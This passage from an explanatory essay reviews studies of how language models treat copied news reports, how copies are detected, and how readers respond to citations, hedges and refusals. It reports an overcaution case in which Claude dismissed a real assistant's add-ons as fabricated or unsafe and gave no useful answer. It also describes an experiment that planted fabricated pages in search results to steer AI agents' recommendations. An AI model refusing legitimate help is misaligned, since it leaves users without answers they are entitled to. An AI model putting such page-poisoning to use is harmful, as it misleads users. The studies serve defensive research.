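Llama 3.2 and phi4, the two small models, treated copies as confirmation. When given three copies, each model accepted more than 50 claims that it had rejected after one report, and rejected none that it had accepted. The note about the copies' common origin made no significant difference to either model. Acceptance did not keep rising with more copies. With ten copies and no note, Llama accepted 44% of the claims and phi4 accepted 50%.

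Gemini Flash instead accepted almost every claim after a single report, so copies could hardly raise its acceptance rate. Gemini Pro's rise from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant, but it accepted every claim backed by three differently worded reports. Different wording is poor evidence of independent reporting now that a language model can reword an article in seconds.

The models accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, because the reports were almost the only evidence they had.

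A true-or-false question leaves no room for doubt, so the researchers also let the models answer "unsure". After reading one report, phi4 answered "unsure" for 68% of the false claims and accepted 33% (the figures are rounded). After three copies of the report, it accepted 96%. Gemini Pro accepted only 11% after one report and answered "unsure" for the rest, but it accepted 59% after three copies and all of them after three differently worded reports.

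The option to say "unsure" therefore made Gemini Pro much more cautious about a lone source, which is what supporters of withholding would want. But copies of that source reduced this caution. Three copies raised the model's acceptance by 48 percentage points when it could say "unsure", compared with 12 points when it could not.

### When somebody labels the copies

With the note, Gemini Pro stopped accepting the false claims, but it also rejected all the true claims about invented people. Three reprints of a wire story are still one report, and Gemini Pro accepted 64% of the claims after one report without the note. If it had been counting sources, it should have accepted a similar share with the note. Metales and colleagues concluded that it treated the note as a warning rather than counting sources.

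Other tests support this reading. A false note calling three copies independent did not significantly raise any model's acceptance. But when a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. Such notes are fairly safe when the goal is to keep out falsehoods, but a mistaken one could make a model reject true news.

A table listing each report's original source, with no instructions for using it, sometimes worked better than the note. It reduced acceptance of three copies to 49% for Gemini Flash, 42% for Llama, and 1% for Gemini Pro. The rate for phi4 was still 88%.

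Some newer models can account for shared sources almost perfectly when the prompt identifies them. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models 2,976 puzzles in which two sources each sent three reports about a yes-or-no question. Each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated which reports shared a source and how closely their errors were linked, so every puzzle had an exact correct probability. Claude Opus 5.5's answer was within 0.001 of that probability in all but two puzzles, and GPT-6.1 Sol's was in all but one.

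Smaller models did worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three reports that shared a source almost the weight of three independent reports, even though they were certain to agree and so were worth only one. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the probability it was given at the start.

Shao and colleagues also tested a common remedy, an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. This helped Haiku when the other reports added nothing. When the reports shared a source but had independent errors, it raised the expected squared error of Opus and Sol by about a third, because both models discarded useful evidence. Counting each source once is right for exact copies, but too strict when a newspaper sends two reporters to different places.

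In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models short scenarios with conflicting reports, each labeled with its source. They then changed one detail at a time and measured how far the models' choices moved. Adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 5.7 percentage points, while giving that speaker a separate observation moved them by 58.7 points. Giving the speaker a separate observation moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75.0 points and GPT-6 Sol's by 42.3. However, a model that uses source labels in one task may not use them in another.

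In another part of the test, the researchers varied the sources' independence, track records for accuracy, and quality of evidence together. Independence still moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points, but it moved GPT-6 Sol's by only 0.7, possibly because GPT-6 Sol relied so heavily on track records. When two opposing sources swapped track records, GPT-6 Sol switched sides every time.

These experiments show that the best models can weigh copies correctly, at least when the prompt gives the origin of every report. A chatbot reading search results has to find the origins itself, which none of the experiments tested.

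### Copies under one name or several

Models also favor some sources over others, and repetition can reverse these preferences. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or event, and attributed the tables to different invented sources. They measured how the attribution changed the probability that the model would choose each answer.

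The models generally ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals (named people and social media users) last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The ranking resembles the fixed scores that some developers assign by hand, but the models learned it in training.

Schuster and colleagues then had the social media side outnumber a single government table. The figures are average changes in the models' preference, in percentage points.

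| Support for the social media answer | Change |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 |
| One table attributed to both users | 6.2 |

Repeating the table made the models prefer social media to the government, even when both copies came from the same user. Naming two users above a single table gave the answer as much support as two separate tables, but the models still preferred the government. They responded mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of people behind it.

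Telling models that repetition "should not influence your choice" weakened its effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Extra training worked better. In one small model, training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

A test of AI search agents produced a seemingly opposite result. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) placed fabricated pages among real search results on health, finance, law and consumer technology, and measured how often an agent recommended the product or service that the pages promoted. Over 264 manipulated searches per model, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Across all 13 models, the most effective type of single-source attack succeeded 14% of the time, while the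 two types that used several sources succeeded 25% and 37% of the time.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of sources more systematically, but only with Gemini 3 Flash. In one type of attack, the success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating a single source up to three times left the rate roughly unchanged, and moving the pages up or down the results made no significant difference. The researchers had fabricated all of the sources, so they only appeared to be distinct.

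So repetition had a strong effect in two of the studies and no effect in the third. This is partly because copies can appear under one outlet's name or under several, and Metales and colleagues tested both.

| Model | One report | Three copies, one outlet | Three copies, three outlets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 0% | 71% |
| phi4 | 21% | 62% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% |
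| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 61% | 76% |

For Llama, the whole increase came from the extra names, while phi4 responded to repeated text as well as to new names. Llama's result fits the search agent's, since in both cases repeating one source had no effect, but sources that appeared separate were very persuasive.

The distinction doesn't explain the results of Schuster and colleagues, where one user's repeated table had nearly as much effect as two users' tables. A difference between models can't be the full explanation either, because Metales and colleagues also tested the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, although they used a compressed copy. The tasks may matter more. Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two conflicting answers, whereas Metales and colleagues asked whether one unopposed claim was true. Repetition might tip a close choice more easily than it makes an unfamiliar claim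 believable. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) also reports that repeated assertions can put as much pressure on a model as several distinct speakers.

When one site repeats a claim, a search system can remove the duplicate passages before the model reads them. Copies published under several names are harder to deal with in practice, because they look like corroboration and removing them requires software that recognises copies.

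### Why missed copies defeat a count

Metales and colleagues simulated a model that keeps learning from the news and counts sources with imperfect software to decide which claims to accept. A chatbot that required corroboration would face the same decision. Half of the true claims had one independent source, and the rest had two or three. Each copied lie had one original report and ten copies.

The table compares two counting rules with two systems in which phi4 judged the evidence. In the last row, phi4 saw only the earliest report from each group of copies the software had identified. "Coordinated lies" came from two outlets that agreed on a false story without copying each other.

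| System | Truths accepted | Copied lies | Reworded copies | Coordinated lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Accept after two apparently independent sources | 50% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| phi4 reads every report | 51% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| phi4 reads one report per group | 50% | 33% | 67% | 60% |

Counting reports failed badly because every copied lie appeared in 11 reports, while most true claims appeared in fewer than three. The two-source rule did better but still accepted a larger share of copied lies than of true claims.

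The software recognised 92% of lightly edited copies. If it catches or misses each copy independently, it has a 43% chance of catching all ten (0.92¹⁰). In the other 57% of cases, it misses at least one, and the lie appears to have a second source. With 20 copies, the chance of missing at least one rises to 81%. Even software that caught 99% of copies would miss at least one of ten about 10% of the time.

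Anyone spreading a lie can therefore improve its chances by publishing more copies, while an honest claim with a single source gets only one chance. In another set of runs, the researchers assumed slightly better software and varied how many true claims had only one source.

| Truths with one source | Truths accepted by the two-source rule |
|---|---|
| 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 22% |

The rule accepted between 43% and 46% of copied lies throughout. When most truths had only one source, as they might on an obscure subject, it accepted copied lies at about twice the rate of truths.

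A model that treated reports as copies by default, as Langlois and Seignobos advised, would not count an undetected copy as a second source. But it would also reject many claims that do have two independent sources.

Using the same software to remove copies before a model judges the evidence worked better. The share of copied lies that phi4 accepted fell from 57% to 33%, and it still accepted almost as many truths. All four models accepted fewer copied lies this way, and none had its acceptance of truths fall by more than about four percentage points on average. Gemini Flash improved least, from 75% to 65%, because it tended to accept the one report that remained.

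### Recognising a rewritten article

Software that compares wording does not work on thorough rewrites. Metales and colleagues had phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite the same 200 articles while keeping the facts, names and numbers. Their original software linked none of the rewrites to their sources.

They therefore tried a measure they call entity novelty. A program lists the names, places, dates, figures and quotations in the later article and calculates what share of them are missing from the earlier one. If the share is below 0.4, the program treats the later article as a copy. The idea is that someone who reports an event independently will usually find another witness or a new figure, while a rewrite mostly reuses the old ones.

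Suppose a story about the swimming pool, based on the council's press release, mentions the council, a councillor, the date of the vote, the 7–4 result and a saving of £220,000. An AI rewrite keeps all five details and adds the street name. Only one of its six details is new, so its novelty is 0.17 and the program correctly labels it a copy.

Suppose a reporter at another paper works from the same press release but also phones the swimming club. The article keeps four of the original details and adds the club's name, its chair, its 130 members and the year it was founded. Half of its eight details are new, so the program treats the article as independent. The interview is new evidence about the club, but the press release is still the paper's only source for the vote.

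The researchers' results show how common this problem is.

| Later article | Share treated as a copy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 74% |
| Natural reworking of the same source | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The test rarely flagged independent reporting as copying, but it missed 52 of the 63 natural reworkings. The reworkings had a median novelty of 0.57, close to the 0.68 for independent reports, so moving the threshold would not solve the problem. A threshold of 0.5 would catch 30% of the reworkings and wrongly flag 5% of the independent reports. The test also doesn't compare what articles say about the people they name, so it can treat "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" as copies.

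A better test would have to trace each claim separately, since one article can contain both original reporting and a line from a press release. Metales and colleagues suggest using the clues that journalists use, such as agency credits, outlet ownership, publication times and shared errors, but they did not test these.

The measure was still useful against AI rewrites. In another experiment, the researchers inserted claims into real news articles and ran both kinds of software on them. When phi4 saw one report from each group, it accepted 14% of the reworded lies instead of 67%. It accepted 34% when the rewrites contained invented details. Its acceptance of ordinary copies fell from 57% to 9%, but that result is partly circular because the same software had found those copies.

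phi4 lost 2.4 percentage points of truths in exchange, and Llama lost 10. Llama had depended on repetition to accept true claims as well as false ones, so removing the copies removed much of what had persuaded it.

Counting also worked better here than in the simulation. The two-source rule accepted 10% of lies in plain rewrites and 45% when the rewrites had invented details. The software's mistakes tended to cluster in the same few articles, and it could link a copy to another copy as well as to the original. The simple calculation above, which treats every miss as independent, was therefore too pessimistic for these articles. The rewrites came from one model and only 20 original articles, so someone trying harder to avoid detection might succeed more often.

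### Agreement without copying

Even perfect copy detection would not catch outlets that coordinate on a false story and write it up separately. On the real articles, the two-source rule accepted 99% of these false stories. Removing copies did not help phi4 or Llama, because there were hardly any to remove.

A counting rule is particularly vulnerable to fabricated pages because a deceiver can learn from it how many agreeing pages to produce. Chen and colleagues prompted agents to require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim and to take other precautions. This made the fabricated pages less successful but didn't stop them.

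| Model | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the fabricated pages in the main test without this prompt. It often pointed out that some results might be coordinated, and it based its answers on the others. At least one model could therefore sometimes detect suspicious agreement in ordinary search results.

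Claude also rejected real products. In a side test with no fabricated pages, Chen and colleagues asked for add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, in ten situations where a bad add-on could do serious harm. Claude dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe in eight cases and gave no useful answer in any of the ten. GPT-5.4-mini, which had been almost as hard to fool in the main test, answered all ten well. But when the researchers added fabricated pages, GPT-5.4-mini recommended the invented add-on every time, while Claude never did.

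Ten situations are too few to estimate how often Claude rejects real products, and it made no such mistake in three tests with Hermes Agent, a similar assistant. The stakes also seemed to matter, since Claude stopped dismissing the product when the researchers changed four of the OpenClaw tasks so that the add-on could only read information. It still failed to give a useful answer in three of those four.

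## How readers respond to citations, hedges and refusals

A model that recognised every copy would still have to tell people what it had found, and they might ignore it. Each of the four positions depends on an assumption about readers. Reporting and citing a document works best if people open the link. A label helps only if people notice it and doubt the right claims. Withholding a claim relies on people looking for a better source when they get no answer, instead of switching to a chatbot that guesses. Grading requires the least of readers, but someone who sees only a plain sentence can't correct a bad grade.

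Researchers who test these assumptions measure either trust (how credible people say an answer is) or reliance (whether they adopt the answer as their own). The most useful experiments count acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, because a link that raises trust in both equally doesn't help readers tell them apart.

### What a citation does to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some people saw relevant links, while others saw random ones taken from other participants' questions. On a ten-point scale, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

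Readers trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones. Their estimated trust was about 0.13 points higher with random links than with no links, a difference too small to mean much.

People who checked a citation, by moving the mouse over its number to see the web address, trusted the answer less. People did this for only 9.8% of the answers that had citations. Ding and colleagues expected doubt to lead people to check, and this result doesn't show that checking lowers trust. People who checked a random link did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less, which fits their explanation.

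Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran an experiment with 4,927 American adults in spring 2024. Participants rated text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. Adding links raised trust by a tiny but reliable 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one did not change trust significantly. Participants spent about six seconds longer on pages with links, but they apparently did not use that time to identify the bad ones.

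### How often people open the source

Other experiments recorded clicks, which are better evidence of checking than mouse movements. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), people who answered medical questions with an AI system's help clicked a link for 31% to 35% of its answers, depending on their group. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered hard trivia questions and clicked a source for 26% of the answers that had sources. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), the rate was 56% among people who saw ordinary answers to medical questions, but their screen prominently displayed the links and a search box.

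Individuals varied widely around these averages. In the trivia experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source, while 45 opened one every time they could. The rate also depends on the setting, and was 64% when Kim and colleagues had 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants in all three click experiments were paid to answer questions, so ordinary users probably open fewer links.

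Some people read a link's title without opening the link. One participant in *I'm Not Sure, But…* assumed an answer was right if the title agreed with it. The title of Thomas Germain's article on hot-dog eating would have passed that check.

Showing evidence next to the answer may work better than expecting people to click. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), people were more confident in their accuracy ratings for true answers than for false ones, and the gap was larger when they had web search results.

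### Whether sources lead to better decisions

Kim and colleagues also measured whether sources helped people reach the right answer. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The table shows how often people adopted its answers.

| Theta's answer included | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation or sources | 67% | 78% |
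| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| An explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as a good warning system should.

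The best format depends on how accurate the AI is. In the experiment, people got 52.6% of the questions right with sources alone, 51.5% with sources and an explanation, and 47.7% with an explanation alone. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted in the same way, they would have got 74% right with both, 72% with an explanation alone, and 69% with sources alone. They would have done worst with sources alone because they would have rejected too many right answers.

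Sources helped largely because they were real pages with mostly accurate information, so they often contradicted Theta's wrong answers. In written comments, 45 participants said they followed the sources when these conflicted with Theta. But people who opened a page often still accepted Theta's wrong answer, even though the page probably contradicted it. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click.

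This benefit disappears when the source itself is wrong, because a chatbot's answer still matches its source when it repeats a false opening date from the bakery's website. The closest comparison in the experiment is the right answers, which also matched their sources. Adding sources raised acceptance of those answers from 67% to 73%, and would probably also raise acceptance of the false date.

People notice some contradictions without opening a source. In one wrong answer, Theta put the share of South Americans living in Brazil at more than two thirds, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may be partly due to the questions. An answer drawn from one page is less likely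 to contain such a contradiction than one drawn from several.

Sources also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65% of responses indicated that the person would ask one. This fell to 47% with sources, and to 26% with both sources and an explanation. When a claim has only one source, the most useful follow-up would be "Does anyone else say this?", and a link seems to make people less likely to ask it.

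### How people react to hedges

*I'm Not Sure, But…* reports the main experiment on wording, run in September 2023 with 404 people. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. The AI system was right on four. In two groups it hedged half its answers, chosen at random, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").

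| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges differed significantly from no hedges, with accuracy rising by nine points. The hedges were random, so they contained no information about which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group did about equally well on hedged answers (76%) and unhedged ones (74%), so the phrase seems to have made them warier of the whole system. General wariness helps when an AI is wrong half the time, but with a more accurate one it could lead people to reject good answers. This group was also less willing to use the system again.

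Impersonal hedges had a more targeted effect. People who saw them agreed with 85% of unhedged answers and 71% of hedged ones. A lone-source label needs to do the same, lowering confidence in one claim without making people distrust everything around it. "According to its own website" is also impersonal, but the experiment didn't test phrases that name a source.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 64% of those with "I believe it's" and 84% of those with "I'm pretty confident it's".

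Hedges improve decisions most when they mark the claims that are wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges placed only on the AI's wrong statements with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty. With the first kind, people's acceptance of wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct statements barely changed. With the second kind, the AI hedged 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 16 points for the wrong statements it hedged and by 18 points for correct statements overall. Neither change was statistically significant, but the results give no sign that these hedges helped people tell right from wrong. Models also leave most of their errors unhedged. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers had no hedge.

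#### When a warning replaces checking

More detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people AI answers to eight medical questions, and half of the answers were wrong. One group saw a single score for the model's uncertainty in each answer, another saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and another saw uncertain words shaded red. A control group saw no uncertainty information.

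Shading words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Scoring each step left agreement unchanged, but people clicked a link for 32% of answers, down from 56%, and searched the web less. None of the displays improved accuracy, which ranged from 62% to 66%. Better uncertainty estimates might have helped, since the model's were not very good and the researchers deliberately left them that way to reflect current methods.

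The researchers suggest that people who saw a score for each step felt able to judge the answer without outside sources. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, by contrast, people who saw first-person hedges searched the web for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. A short expression of doubt may make people want to check an answer, whereas a detailed diagram may give the impression that somebody has already checked it. The long label for the Tarnbeck water jug, with its account of three searches and 31 pages, could discourage checking in the same way.

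### A warning about missing support

Of these researchers, Li and Aral came closest to telling readers that a claim lacked corroboration. They showed one group AI Overviews without links, in which some statements were highlighted in green or orange. Green meant that Google Search had found similar content, and orange meant that it had found either content likely to differ from the statement or nothing relevant.

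Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average, more than links raised it. Pages with only orange highlights scored 0.34 points lower than pages with both colours. Li and Aral report that trust fell on both kinds of page, but if each kind appeared about equally often, these figures imply that the fall was negligible on pages with both colours. A chatbot might therefore be able to mark doubtful claims without damaging trust in the whole answer, if it also marks the well-supported ones.

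People spent about five seconds less on highlighted pages than on plain ones. The warnings made people more doubtful but didn't make them look more closely, although these readers had no links to follow.

The orange highlight covered both claims that other pages contradict and claims that no page mentions, although contradicted claims deserve more doubt. The researchers placed it on statements they knew had conflicting evidence online. A lone-source claim differs from both kinds because one page supports it. The experiment measured trust and willingness to share, not whether people could tell true statements from false ones. A direct test would give people the same claim and link with and without the words "the only source found", and would include both true and false claims.

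### How people react to refusals

People dislike refusals more than wrong answers, at least when they don't know for certain that the answers are wrong. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 experiment in which 599 Americans saw an AI's responses to 18 general questions on subjects such as health and law. They rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5. Some responses were true, some contained planted errors, and in most groups two or four were refusals.

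Wherever refusals appeared, people were most satisfied with true answers, then false answers, then refusals. They rated false answers only about 0.8 points out of 5 lower for accuracy than true ones, so many of them probably didn't realise how wrong the false answers were.

Some refusals included a reason, either that the AI couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. A model withholding an uncorroborated claim would give a similar reason.

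| Refusals out of 18 | Satisfaction without a reason | Satisfaction with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal helped when refusals were rare, but when they were frequent, the gain was smaller and not significant. It made no difference which reason the AI gave. Two refusals with reasons lowered average satisfaction across all 18 responses only slightly, from 3.38 to 3.21.

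Participants also rated an AI's answers no more accurate when it refused some questions than when it never refused. Its refusals did not give it the extra credibility that a careful expert might gain by declining to answer.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found a similar dislike of refusals made for safety reasons. People rated them well below full compliance, and adding an explanation closed only part of the gap. A refusal for lack of evidence doesn't imply that the user has asked for something improper, so people may not dislike both kinds equally.

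#### What people do next

Nahar and colleagues showed people prepared responses to questions they had not chosen, so the experiment couldn't show whether a real user would rephrase the question, try another chatbot or give up. *I'm Not Sure, But…* offers indirect evidence. People without AI reported using their own web search for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% in the group whose AI never hedged, and they answered more questions correctly.

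This suggests that people who get no answer from a chatbot will often search for themselves, and can be better off for it. However, the participants had to answer every question, and the AI they went without was wrong half the time. Someone mildly curious about when a bakery opened may not bother to search. A search may also lead to the same single page, without a model that could point out that it is the only source.

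#### Ratings and training

Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is one reason chatbots give such long explanations, since people prefer longer, more detailed answers. The same process could discourage refusals. If a developer used satisfaction scores like those in the refusal experiment, a plausible error would receive a higher reward than an honest refusal, and the model would learn to guess.

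This is a reasonable inference, but none of these experiments involved training a model on such ratings. A developer could avoid the problem by having raters check the facts before they score an answer. The same check would help with links and explanations, which make answers more popular whether or not the answers are right.

### What each position can expect from readers

The main difficulty for supporters of withholding is how often the rule would apply. People accept an occasional refusal that comes with a reason, but when four of 18 questions were refused, giving a reason no longer helped. A strict two-source rule would exceed that rate on obscure subjects, and perhaps on ordinary ones. Applying the rule only to accusations and drug doses would make refusals rarer and so easier to accept. Langlois and Seignobos recommended a milder version, telling readers about the document without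 endorsing it. This might avoid much of the annoyance, but none of these experiments tested it.

Grading claims spares readers both frequent refusals and constant warnings. But people accept fluent explanations of wrong answers, so they are unlikely to catch a false claim that the model has graded too generously. Their main protection is then the link to the source, so a model should include it even when it grades a claim highly and states it plainly.

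The evidence for labels is encouraging but indirect. People respond to warnings, and respond well when the warnings mark the right claims. Since many people never open a link, the important words have to be in the sentence itself. A system that labels claims at random, or far too many of them, would only make people distrust good answers.

Reporting what a document says and citing it depends most on readers opening the link, and even in paid experiments they often don't. When the source is wrong, the citation can make readers trust it more than they should. Those who don't open the link trust an answer with one citation almost as much as an answer with five, while those who do find a page that agrees with the answer, which looks like confirmation. Removing the link would be worse, because readers could no longer see where the claim came from.
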